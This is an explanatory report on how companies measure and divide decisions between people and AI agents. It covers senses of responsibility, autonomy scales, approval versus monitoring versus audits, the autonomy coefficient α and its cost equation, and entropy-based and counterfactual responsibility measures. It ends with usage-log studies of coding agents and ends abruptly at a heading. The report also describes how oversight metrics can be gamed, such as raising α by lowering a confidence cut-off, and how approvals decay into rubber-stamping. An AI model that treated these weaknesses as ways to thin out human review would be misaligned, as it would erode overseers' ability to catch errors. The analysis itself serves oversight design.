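# Measuring and adjusting how decisions are divided between people and AI in company workflows

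## What is divided between people and AI systems

Many companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions in routine workflows, such as whether to pay an invoice, refund a customer or send an application on to the next stage. Typically the AI system decides some cases alone and proposes decisions on others for an employee to confirm or change. People decide the remaining cases themselves. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending a payment. The division matters more with agents than with software that only gives advice, because an agent's wrong decision can take effect before anyone has looked at it.

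An obvious way to measure the division is to count the cases in which a decision takes effect without a person acting first. Their share of all cases is the automation share, written α. Other measures include an "autonomy coefficient" for the share of decisions each side makes and a scale from 0 to 5 on which the research organisation Epoch AI rates tasks. All of these measures depend on an assumption about what the company has divided. People often say it is "responsibility", but that word covers at least four different things.

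### Four things called responsibility

In a hypothetical case, a supplier sends a company the same bill twice, under two reference numbers. An AI agent reads the second copy, matches it to a purchase order and recommends payment. A clerk, who can approve or refuse the payment, sees nothing wrong on the screen and approves it, so the company pays twice.

The agent did the reading and matching, and the clerk had the authority to decide. But the outcome depended mainly on the agent's matching, because the clerk's screen showed no trace of the first copy. The head of finance, who never saw the invoice, must explain the double payment to the auditors. In this ordinary case, the work, the authority, the influence on the outcome and the duty to answer for it are divided among three parties.

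Lawyers and philosophers have long made similar distinctions. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) takes four senses of responsibility from that literature: role responsibility (the duties that come with a post), causal responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. Causal responsibility is how far an outcome depended on one party's contribution. Accountability means having to answer for an outcome, whoever or whatever produced it. A company can assign accountability by writing a name in a document, but it cannot assign causal responsibility that way, because that depends on what the person knew, what they could do, and how often their contribution made a difference.

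Douer and Meyer give three reasons why a person's actual influence may not match their duties. First, the person may lack the authority to do what the post requires, which is known as a responsibility-authority double bind. Second, the person may have the authority but be unable to use it sensibly because the system is too opaque. Third, the person may be free to override every decision and still have little effect on results, because of chance and the way the automation performs. For example, a clerk may be able to reject any payment but rarely spot the bad ones. The law may still hold such a person fully responsible. The literature uses the term "moral crumple zones" for people who are blamed when a system fails even though they had little control over it.

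Douer and Meyer's argument is theoretical, and they had mainly autonomous weapons in mind. But the pattern was familiar in ordinary workplaces well before their work. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which automation had left operators with very high responsibility and very little to do.

Authority can be split further. In *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) separate the authority to carry out a task from the authority to break it into parts, to start new tasks unprompted, and to change how the participants work together. In their account, an agent's level of autonomy depends on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, so the same invoice agent could have full authority over a stationery bill and none over a builder's.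 They illustrate the scheme on one software tool but do not test it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes permission to take part in an action from how independently the action may go ahead. For example, an agent may have permission to handle payments but have to wait for approval each time.

People can also stop making decisions that are still formally theirs. *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), from the London School of Innovation (LSI), describes a hypothetical recruitment team that lets a model rank candidates for convenience. The hiring managers eventually stop challenging the ranking, though nobody decided to hand over the shortlist. LSI gives no data, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that an organisation chart is weak evidence of who decides. LSI recommends naming individuals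 for each responsibility, including one who owns the business outcome, one who owns the risk from the model and one who can pause the system. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization*, which is consultancy advice and also offers little evidence, distinguishes people who use an agent's output from those who build and tune the agent. In the case of the double payment, the head of finance might answer for the money and the team that configured the matching for the fault.

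### From a list of functions to levels of automation

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked who should do what since long before the present AI systems. They call the problem function allocation, and its classic text is a report on air traffic control by ten psychologists under the editorship of Paul Fitts. Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, credited people with six advantages over the machines of the day:

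- detecting small amounts of light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Machines did better than people at five things: responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely; doing repetitive, routine tasks; storing information briefly and then erasing it completely; reasoning deductively, including computation; and doing many things at once.

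Some of the entries are out of date. Software now finds patterns and generalises from examples, which the list assigned to people in 1951. The psychologists had qualified the comparison because nobody could foresee what machines people would build, and by 1962 Fitts regarded making such a list as a trap he had fallen into. A more lasting problem is that this kind of list assigns each function either to people or to machines, and most office work with AI fits neither category.

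*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) presents a ten-level scale in a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, where an operator and a computer shared control. At level 1 the human makes and carries out every decision, and at level 10 the computer acts on its own and informs the human only if it decides to. Companies mostly use arrangements between these two levels. Hasan and colleagues place systems that only make suggestions somewhere in levels 2 to 4, and systems that carry out tasks a person has delegated to them in levels 5 to 6, though they call this mapping interpretive.

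A single scale still gives one number to a job with several parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. In the double payment, gathering and analysis were almost entirely automatic, and the decision was shared, at least formally. If the clerk had to release the money by hand, the last function was manual. Describing that workflow as "human-controlled" overlooks the first two functions, where the mistake arose.

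Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, which counts against sorting work into one pile for people and another for AI. A clerk who no longer reads invoices may know much less about the suppliers after a year, which would make the clerk's approval less useful.

### Five roles for the user

A more recent scale, for AI agents, is based on the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple one that runs calculations unattended in the background has high autonomy. To illustrate this, the paper describes how one agent, with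 the same model and tools, would handle the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI with the user in each of five roles.

As an operator (level 1), the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request, for instance by summarising a study the user has opened. A collaborator (level 2) shares planning and execution with the agent, and can edit its plan or take over its work at any time. A consultant (level 3) gives expertise and preferences when the agent, which leads the work, asks for them. The consultant can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take control or edit the output directly. An approver (level 4) deals with the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or proposes a consequential action, and can specify in advance which actions need approval. An observer (level 5) can only read activity logs and press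 an emergency off-switch.

These names are easy to confuse with those of an older scale, so a company that reports "consultant-level" AI could mean either of two arrangements. In the scale of Morris and colleagues (2023), which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces in a survey of definitions, the consultant is the AI, and it takes on a substantive role only when a human invokes it. In the scale of Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, and the agent is in charge of the plan.

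The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading agents that companies build for themselves, already uses the five roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. That seems a sensible default, but an agent's level is a poor measure of its risk. Feng and colleagues themselves compare an agent that can earn revenue alone with one that needs a user's simple approval to do so, and conclude that the risks are similar.

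A level also does not determine how much the person decides. If an agent pays most invoices alone and asks for approval above a certain amount, its user is an approver whether it asks about one invoice in seven or one in a thousand.

### Approval, monitoring and checking afterwards

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets people notice, stop, correct or reverse what an AI system does. Its three basic forms are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing.

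Under approval before action, the payment waits until the clerk has agreed to it. This gives the person the strongest formal control but delays the payment, and its effectiveness depends on how carefully the clerk checks. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems for approvers, since a user who has lost interest approves with less care.

Under monitoring with power to stop, the payment goes out unless someone intervenes in time. In their 1951 report, Fitts and his co-authors held that people are poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive during long stretches of inactivity, and sometimes fall asleep. They added that even an alert monitor can take over sensibly only with a good picture of the situation just before the emergency. They suggested having machines check people instead, to prevent serious mistakes. They also listed the claim that people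 are poor monitors as a hypothesis that still needed testing in different kinds of work, and the same caution should apply to an accounts department.

A person who checks a payment after it has been made can only reverse it, claim the money back or change the system for next time. LSI considers spot checks adequate where the possible harm is bounded and reversible, and calls for a human decision where it is material or hard to remedy. For example, a company can usually recover an overpayment to a regular supplier, but often can't recover a payment to a fraudster's account. If the checkers draw automated cases at random, they can also use this audit sample to estimate how often the AI system errs.

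Only decisions that a person approves before they take effect lower the automation share, α. A payment that a person could have stopped, or will check next week, counts towards α just as much as one that nobody will look at. Two companies with the same α can therefore have very different oversight.

### An invented invoice workflow

In this invented example, a company receives 10,000 invoices a month. An AI agent pays or refuses 8,500 of them on its own and gets 2% wrong. The agent only proposes decisions on the other 1,500, which are larger or more doubtful, and 20% of its proposals are wrong. Reviewers correct half of these errors and introduce no new ones.

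| | AI decides alone | AI proposes, a person reviews | All invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices a month | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Share of the money | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Wrong decisions or proposals by the AI | 170 (2%) | 300 (20%) | 470 (4.7%) |
| Corrections by reviewers | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Errors that remain | 170 (2%) | 150 (10%) | 320 (3.2%) |

The workflow is 85% automated by count, because 8,500 of 10,000 decisions take effect without a person acting first. It is 40% automated by value, because the average reviewed invoice is eight and a half times as large as the average automated one. People altered what the AI system would have done in 150 of the 10,000 cases, a changed share of 1.5%. A supplier of AI software could truthfully advertise the 85%, a finance director could truthfully tell the board that people review most of the money, and someone arguing that the reviewers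 hardly matter would quote the 1.5%.

That last argument would be a bad one, because the reviewers remove almost a third of the AI system's mistakes while changing very few cases. Without their 150 corrections, the company would have 470 errors a month instead of 320. But they correct only half of the AI system's errors that are shown to them, a share called the catch rate.

No single number describes this division, and choosing which number to use is partly a policy choice. The 85% value of α depends on the threshold the company set for sending invoices to review. If the company changed the threshold so that another 1,000 invoices went to a clerk, α would immediately fall to 75% without any change to the agent or staff.

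A real company would also lack some of the figures in the table. Its software would log the 8,500 automated decisions, the 1,500 reviews and the 150 changes, but not the 170 errors that nobody looked for or the 150 that reviewers missed. To find those, the company would have to audit a sample of the automated invoices and check the reviewed ones a second time. This could be worthwhile, because if errors are equally likely on large and small invoices within each group, the wrongly decided invoices account for 6.8% of the company's spending. Human reviewers have already seen the invoices that make up nearly nine tenths of that sum.

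## Formulas for the share of decisions each side makes

On its own, α doesn't show whether a value such as 0.85 is good or bad. Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, add a standard that a system must meet before a company may sell it as AI. They want to stop "Human-Instead-of-AI", in which a company advertises an automated product while hidden workers make most of the decisions. From outside, this can look like careful human oversight.

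### The autonomy coefficient and its cost equation

The coefficient is the number of decisions the AI system makes alone, including those that people only check afterwards, divided by the total number of decisions. It is therefore the same as the automation share, and equals 0.85 in the invoice workflow.

Mairittha and colleagues consider a design sound when the value is between 0.8 and 1 and people handle a small number of risky or novel cases. They say that below 0.5, a product marketed as AI is really a human service. They assert these thresholds without deriving them from data.

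They also give an equation for the total cost of N cases:

C = N × [α(τA + γτR) + (1 − α)(τA + τH)]

Here τA is the cost of running a case through the AI system, τH the cost of having a person handle it, and τR the cost of reviewing an automated decision afterward. People review a share γ of automated decisions. Since every case incurs τA, the cost per case simplifies to τA + αγτR + (1 − α)τH. Moving one case from a person to the AI system saves τH and adds γτR on average, so the cost per case falls as α rises whenever τH is greater than γτR.

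Suppose that in the invoice workflow the agent costs as much per invoice as 0.1 minutes of staff time, a reviewer takes 6 minutes, an audit takes 3 minutes, and the company audits 5% of automated decisions.

| Minutes a month | α = 0.85 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Audits | 1,275 | 1,425 |
| Reviewers | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 11,275 | 5,425 |

Raising α from 0.85 to 0.95 saves 5,850 minutes, or 97.5 hours, a month. But the equation has no term for errors, so audits only add time. With these values, total time is always lowest at α = 1 with no audits.

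The missing term can easily reverse the result. If the 1,000 invoices that move to the agent keep their 20% error rate, the agent gets 200 of them wrong. Reviewers would have corrected half of those. If audits measure errors but do not correct them, 100 more errors go uncorrected each month, and the change saves staff time only if those errors take up less than 58.5 minutes each on average. Noticing a double payment, tracing it and reclaiming the money from the supplier could easily take longer.

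The break-even point depends heavily on which invoices move. If the company moved the 1,000 least doubtful ones and the agent got only 5% of them wrong, 25 more errors would go uncorrected, and the change would save time overall as long as each error took up less than 234 minutes. Allocation rules that include the loss from errors make this comparison case by case.

The equation also uses the same τH for every case that people handle. The easiest cases to automate are probably also the quickest to review. Suppose the 1,000 simpler invoices take 4 minutes each and the remaining 500 take 10. The average is still 6 minutes, but automating the simpler ones now saves only 3,850 minutes.

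### The deployment gate

Mairittha and colleagues propose that a system be tested in two stages before release, with a target for α such as 0.8. In the offline stage, the developers run the system on held-out test cases and measure the share on which its confidence exceeds a cut-off, θ. If the share is below the target, they must rework the system or market it as a human-powered service.

In the shadow stage, the system decides real cases, but its decisions have no effect. People decide the same cases without seeing its answers. A case on which they disagree counts as needing a human, and the shadow value of α is the share of cases on which they agree. If α reaches the target, the system goes live. The developers then keep monitoring α and retrain the system if α stays below the target.

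The gate is stricter than the definition, which sets the threshold at 0.5. A system with an α of 0.6 would fail a gate set at 0.8 and be flagged as "Human-Instead-of-AI", even though it does not meet the definition.

A more serious problem is that α now stands for three different quantities: the share of decisions that take effect without a person, the share on which the system is confident, and the share on which it agrees with people. Developers can raise the offline value of α by lowering the confidence cut-off, θ. If the invoice agent sends 1,500 of 10,000 invoices to review because its confidence is too low, lowering the cut-off so that it sends only 500 would raise α from 0.85 to 0.95 without improving any decisions.

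The shadow stage is better, because people who have not seen the system's answer cannot copy it. But it counts agreement as success even when both sides are wrong. The invoice agent errs on 470 of 10,000 invoices. Against clerks who always decided correctly, its shadow α would be 0.953. Against clerks who made the same mistake on half of those 470 and no others, it would be about 0.977, so the clerks' mistakes would raise the agent's score. Clerks' errors can also lower the score, since a case that the system gets right and they get wrong counts as a disagreement. Someone has to establish the correct answer in at least a sample of cases before the agreement rate is much use for judging quality.

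The evidence for the scheme comes from one deployed product and its successor. Mairittha and colleagues calculated an α of 0.38 for the older system and found that human time made up over 90% of the resources used for decisions. They then tested the successor at the gate, with a target of 0.8. It failed at first with a value of 0.45, but passed after three rounds of re-engineering with a shadow value of 0.85.

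The paper acknowledges that it is a single case study, that a threshold of 0.5 may not suit fields such as medicine and aviation, and that many companies lack detailed records of how long people spend on decisions. It does not report what the product did, how many decisions it counted, how often either system was wrong, or whether the 0.45 was an offline or a shadow value. The case therefore shows that a development team can raise the number, but not that the product improved.

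The share of minutes spent by people is also weak evidence of hidden labour. In the invoice workflow at α = 0.85, reviewers and auditors account for 10,275 of the 11,275 minutes, or 91%, simply because software takes little time per case.

α serves its original purpose fairly well. A customer who pays for an automated service has a legitimate interest in knowing that people take part in 62% of the decisions, however good those decisions are. The rule that a failing product may still be sold under an honest label is also sensible. But α cannot distinguish hidden human labor from careful human review. It is 0 both for a clinic where a doctor openly confirms every recommendation and for a company that secretly employs people to do everything. If managers treat a high α as a goal in itself, the easiest way to reach it may be to remove useful review.

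### Causal responsibility as a share of uncertainty

In a company with a low α, people act on many cases, but their actions may make little difference. The Responsibility Quantification model of Douer and Meyer addresses this by measuring causal responsibility. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A decision that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a decision whose result is certain has an entropy of 0. In general, a decision's entropy H is the sum of −p log₂ p over its possible results, where p is the probability of each result.

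Human causal responsibility is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the decision that takes effect and Y is everything the AI system measured, concluded and proposed. The denominator is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone knows what the AI system proposed. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. In the model only the person can be the source of that remainder, so the ratio is the person's unique share. It is 0 if the AI system's output settles the decision and 1 if the decision is independent of that output.

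Suppose the agent proposes paying half of the 1,500 reviewed invoices and refusing the other half, and reviewers reverse 10% of the proposals in each group, or 150 in total. Half of the final decisions are still payments, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The final decision matches the agent's proposal with probability 0.9, so its entropy given the proposal is 0.47 bits. The reviewers' causal responsibility is therefore 47%, although they changed only 10% of the proposals.

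That gap arises because the measure is a share of uncertainty, not a share of cases. It also depends on how one-sided the decisions are. If the agent had proposed paying 1,400 of the invoices and refusing 100, and reviewers had again reversed 10% of each group, the reviewers' causal responsibility would be 76%. They would have overruled the agent just as often, but the final decision would have been less uncertain to begin with. A company should therefore be careful about comparing the figure between workflows with different refusal rates.

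The figure also doesn't measure how good the person's contribution was. Reviewers who decided by coin toss would score 100%, while those who reversed every proposal would score 0%, because anyone who knew the proposal could predict the decision perfectly.

### Why formal authority may count for little

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, to work out what it implies for people with the final say. Their example is a weapon system, but the structure is the same when an agent classifies invoices as good or bad. The person sees the classification, has some separate information, and can always overrule the system. The person and the system each have a detection sensitivity, which measures how well they separate the two kinds of case.

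A target is more probable when the system reports one, so a rational person should then need less evidence of their own to conclude that a target is present, and more when the system reports none. The better the system is, the further apart these two standards move, and the less often the person's own observation is strong enough to justify overruling it. If the system is very good, a rational person who is free to overrule it will still almost always agree with it.

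In Douer and Meyer's calculations, human causal responsibility is below 20% when the system's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, and very close to 0 when it is more than three times the person's. If the system's sensitivity is less than a third of the person's, the person is almost fully responsible. When the two are equal, human responsibility is 60–80% if both are poor, since a poor system adds little to what the person already knows, and 40–60% if both are good.

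These values apply when the person and the system's designers weigh errors in the same way. When they weigh errors differently, the person should rely on the system less, even if it is much better at detection. With a system three times as sensitive as the person, the person's causal responsibility rises from under 10% to 40–50% when their decision thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. For example, if a company set an agent to flag any invoice with the slightest irregularity, a clerk would still have to sort the real problems from the false alarms.

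The model gives the same value whether the person must approve each action or can only veto it, because both arrangements leave the final word with the person and the model does not account for time. That seems a real omission for office work, where a payment may go out before a clerk has reviewed it. Douer and Meyer also assume that the person knows how good the system is and uses its output optimally.

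### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

People often fail to do that, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with behaviour. Sixty students played a factory inspector who accepts or rejects items according to the height of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be taller, but their heights overlapped with those of good items. A red or green light showed a classification system's verdict on each item. Participants gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

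The experimenters set the participants' ability by changing how far the two groups overlapped. Every participant worked with two systems, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87% correctly. Only the last 50 of the 100 trials with each system counted, so that participants could learn first.

| Participant's ability | System's ability | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
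|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The prediction failed badly only when low-ability participants worked with the stronger system. They should have followed the light almost always, but they overrated their own judgment, and the larger human share of the decision made the results worse. Their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles.

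A second experiment with 30 students of low ability produced the same gap: the model predicted 12%, and the measured value was 43%. The experiment also tested an equally sensitive system that raised far more alarms, only 51% of which were justified. As the model predicted, participants took on much more responsibility with this system, though the measured value of 85% was higher than the predicted 73%.

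Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and measured values over the six conditions. This supports the model's ordering of the conditions, but it doesn't show that each prediction was accurate, and two were far too low. The task also suited the model better than most jobs would, because participants learned after each item whether they had been right, while a clerk who approves a bad invoice may never find out.

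Participants' ratings of their own contribution correlated closely with the measured values (0.94). On a scale from 1 to 7, participants of low ability rated their contribution 4.3 with the weaker system and 2.5 with the stronger one. But the ratings depended most on how good participants thought the system was, rather than on how much they had actually contributed. If a company asks its reviewers how much they contribute, their answers may therefore reflect their opinion of the software instead.

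These ratings came from questions about reliance and contribution, which could differ from feeling morally responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, found that the number of actions available to overseers significantly affected how morally responsible they felt and how accurately they decided. It did not significantly affect how responsible they held the system's developer.

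### Responsibility for a single decision

An average over many decisions is little help in judging one that went wrong. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) opens with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. But such systems also produce many false alarms, so ignoring a warning is sometimes reasonable.

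Douer and Meyer propose two other measures for single events in which a person chose the action, because a single event gives no distribution from which to calculate entropy. One measures the person's share in the information by comparing three sets of probabilities: what the person should have believed given all the available information, given only the system's information, and given only their own. The share is the distance between the first and second sets, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance between the first and third. It is 0 if the person's own information added nothing to the system's.

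Their other measure is how reasonable the person's action was. It equals 1 if the person chose the option with the highest expected value, given what they knew, and falls exponentially as the expected value of the chosen option drops further below that maximum.

The clerk who approved the double payment would be judged favorably on both measures. Everything on the screen came from the agent, so the clerk's share in the information was 0. With no sign of an earlier copy, approving was the best option available, so its reasonableness was 1. However, the reasonableness score depends on the units in which an investigator expresses value. A choice that is 1 unit worse than the best option scores 0.37, but the same choice scores almost 0 if the investigator counts the loss as 10 smaller units.

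*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) instead defines an action's responsibility for an outcome by how much the outcome depended on it. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before changing the action would have changed the outcome. If someone wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's supporters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

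The same reasoning applies to two reviewers who both approve a bad invoice. If one objection is enough to stop payment, either reviewer could have prevented it alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If payment stops only when both object, one reviewer's objection would have mattered only if the other had objected too, so k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. The reviewers behaved the same way in both cases, and only the company's rule differed. Both reviewers can be fully responsible at once, so these degrees are not shares of a fixed total.

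The double payment required both the agent's recommendation and the clerk's approval, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 under this definition, although the clerk added no information. Chockler and Halpern account for the clerk's ignorance with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. If the clerk thought there was a 1% chance that the invoice was a duplicate, the degree of blame for the double payment is 0.01. It would be close to 1 if the clerk should have searched the payment ledger first and the search would have revealed the earlier copy. Applying the formula therefore requires deciding what the clerk ought to have known, which is probably where an investigation should spend its time.

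Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. The review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on how people assign responsibility within groups. A modified version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' judgments better than a simple test of whether one person's action alone would have changed the result.

The main practical difficulty is that the degree of responsibility depends on the causal model. Chockler and Halpern give the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, but Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. In a model that records only who threw, each has a degree of 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit, Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0. Suzy's returns to 1/2 if the modeller excludes the situation in which Billy throws alone and misses. Two investigators could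 likewise reach different results about an invoice if they disagreed about what to include in the model.

Douer and Meyer object that Chockler and Halpern's measure covers a known set of actions with a known result, while a designer needs an average over cases that have not happened yet. This is a fair objection to using the measure for design, but it matters much less after an accident.

### What data each formula needs

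| Measure | Data needed | Must someone know the right decision? |
|---|---|---|
| α in operation | Whether a person acted before each decision took effect | No |
| Cost equation | α, the audit rate, and the cost of AI handling, human handling and audits | No |
| Offline α | The system's confidence on test cases, and a cut-off | No |
| Shadow α | Separate AI and human decisions on the same cases | No |
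| Measured causal responsibility | AI outputs and final decisions over many cases | No |
| Predicted causal responsibility | Both sides' detection ability and thresholds, the frequency of bad cases and the cost of each kind of error | Yes |
| Measures for a single decision | What the person knew at the time, and the value of each possible result | No |
| Degree of responsibility | A causal model of the case, and its actual outcome | No |
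| Degree of blame | The causal models the person thought possible, or should have, and their probabilities | No |

A company that records each proposal and the final decision could estimate measured causal responsibility from a few months of review logs. But the formula assumes stable conditions, and an update to the agent or a new group of reviewers would violate that assumption. Douer and Meyer advise calculating the measure separately for each stable period and checking how much the result changes under different assumptions.

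Predicted causal responsibility is the only measure in the table that requires knowing which decisions were right. The invoice company could therefore report α and its reviewers' causal responsibility every month without learning about the 170 errors among its automated payments and refusals, and α would still be 0.85 if there were 1,700 errors.

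## What usage records show

Companies that sell AI agents have detailed records of how people and agents share work. Their software can log each user instruction, each agent action and, in some products, each approval. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two studies of such logs in 2026.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sources. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A user types an instruction, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it stops. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for programming.

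The other source is the public application programming interface (API), through which other companies build Claude into their own software. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work. But Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same job, so it separately examines each tool call, which is one action by an agent, such as running a program or sending a message.

### How long agents work without a person

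A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and early January 2026.

The figure then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, bringing in a more varied group, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. If that is right, the figure can move a good deal without any change in how much a given user trusts the agent.

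Anthropic points out that the earlier rise was smooth, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. It concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. To support this, it cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But Anthropic warns that this estimate is not directly comparable with turn length. An agent that did five hours of human work in 20 minutes would record a 20-minute turn, so short turns are weak evidence that users are holding an agent back.

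Anthropic's records of its own staff show that Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These changes are consistent with staff giving a capable agent more freedom, but also with the agent improving and needing less help.

Run time depends on the speed of the model, the difficulty of the task and the user's trust, and it can include time spent waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records from client companies, reports a 99.9th-percentile run time of 94 minutes. Two agents in a small sample of the longest runs were making few decisions. One spent over three hours waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish, and the other ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced no output.

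Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues at Stanford University checked some of these figures in *SWE-chat* (2026), using logs of almost 18,000 sessions that open-source programmers had chosen to publish. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Jellyfish reports a median of one minute, but its formula counts even the shortest turn as a full minute. In all three sources, most turns are very short and a few last around an hour.

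*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of its own agent, Codex, adds up the time that all of a user's agents spend working. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent work on June 11, 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours a day, which is possible because several agents can work at once. That is equivalent to about three agents running around the clock, so these employees must leave most of the work unwatched while it happens, although they may check the results later.

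OpenAI's staff are far from typical in how many agents they run at once. In the week before June 11, 28.6% of them ran five or more simultaneously at some point, while about two thirds of Codex users in other organisations never ran two at the same time.

Johnston and colleagues also used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual account holders who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Although the estimates come from a 0.1% sample of accounts and from a different product, they suggest that harder tasks, as well as greater trust, could explain much of any growth in run time.

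### Why approvals can fall while interruptions rise

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval. In Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions.

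Anthropic attributes both trends to users changing how they supervise, though the first suggests less supervision and the second suggests more. Users who approve every action can stop a mistake before it happens and rarely need to interrupt. Once they turn approval off, they have to watch the agent and step in when it goes wrong.

A hypothetical example shows how much of the rise this could explain. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 of every 100 turns. A user who must approve each action stops all 10 mistakes, 5 by refusing the action and 5 by interrupting, so the interruption rate is 5%. With auto-approval on, the same user can only interrupt, and does so in 9 of the 10 turns. The interruption rate rises to 9%, even though the user stops one fewer mistake.

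A higher interruption rate doesn't prove closer supervision. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The published rates also average all sessions at a given level of experience, so they don't show whether the interruptions happened in auto-approved sessions. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so a user would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 before Anthropic published the study in February. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

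Auto-approval may also have risen for reasons other than trust. According to *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjustable autonomy for coding agents, programmers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for some time. The same programmer may want strict control over some files and much less over others. Some users may also have wanted fewer prompts all along and taken a while to change the default.

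Anthropic argues from these trends that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) gives some independent support for the premise that people can approve actions without understanding them. Developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand. But the usage data show only that experienced users give up step-by-step approval, not that they catch as many serious errors afterwards. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells the product that such a rule would slow down.

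Interruptions are also only a small part of how people correct agents. Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back after about 46%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that the result was broken. The second figure is rough because a model classified the messages, and it matched human labels on whether a message was pushback in only 79 of 100 test cases. Even so, a company that counted only interruptions would probably miss most corrections.

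The two groups disagree about how often the agent asks for help. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked questions in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. One possible reason for the difference is that they didn't count questions typed at the end of an ordinary reply, since their example of a question is a call to a special question tool. Neither figure is a safe estimate of how often agents seek help until someone applies both definitions to the same logs.

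### Human involvement in individual actions

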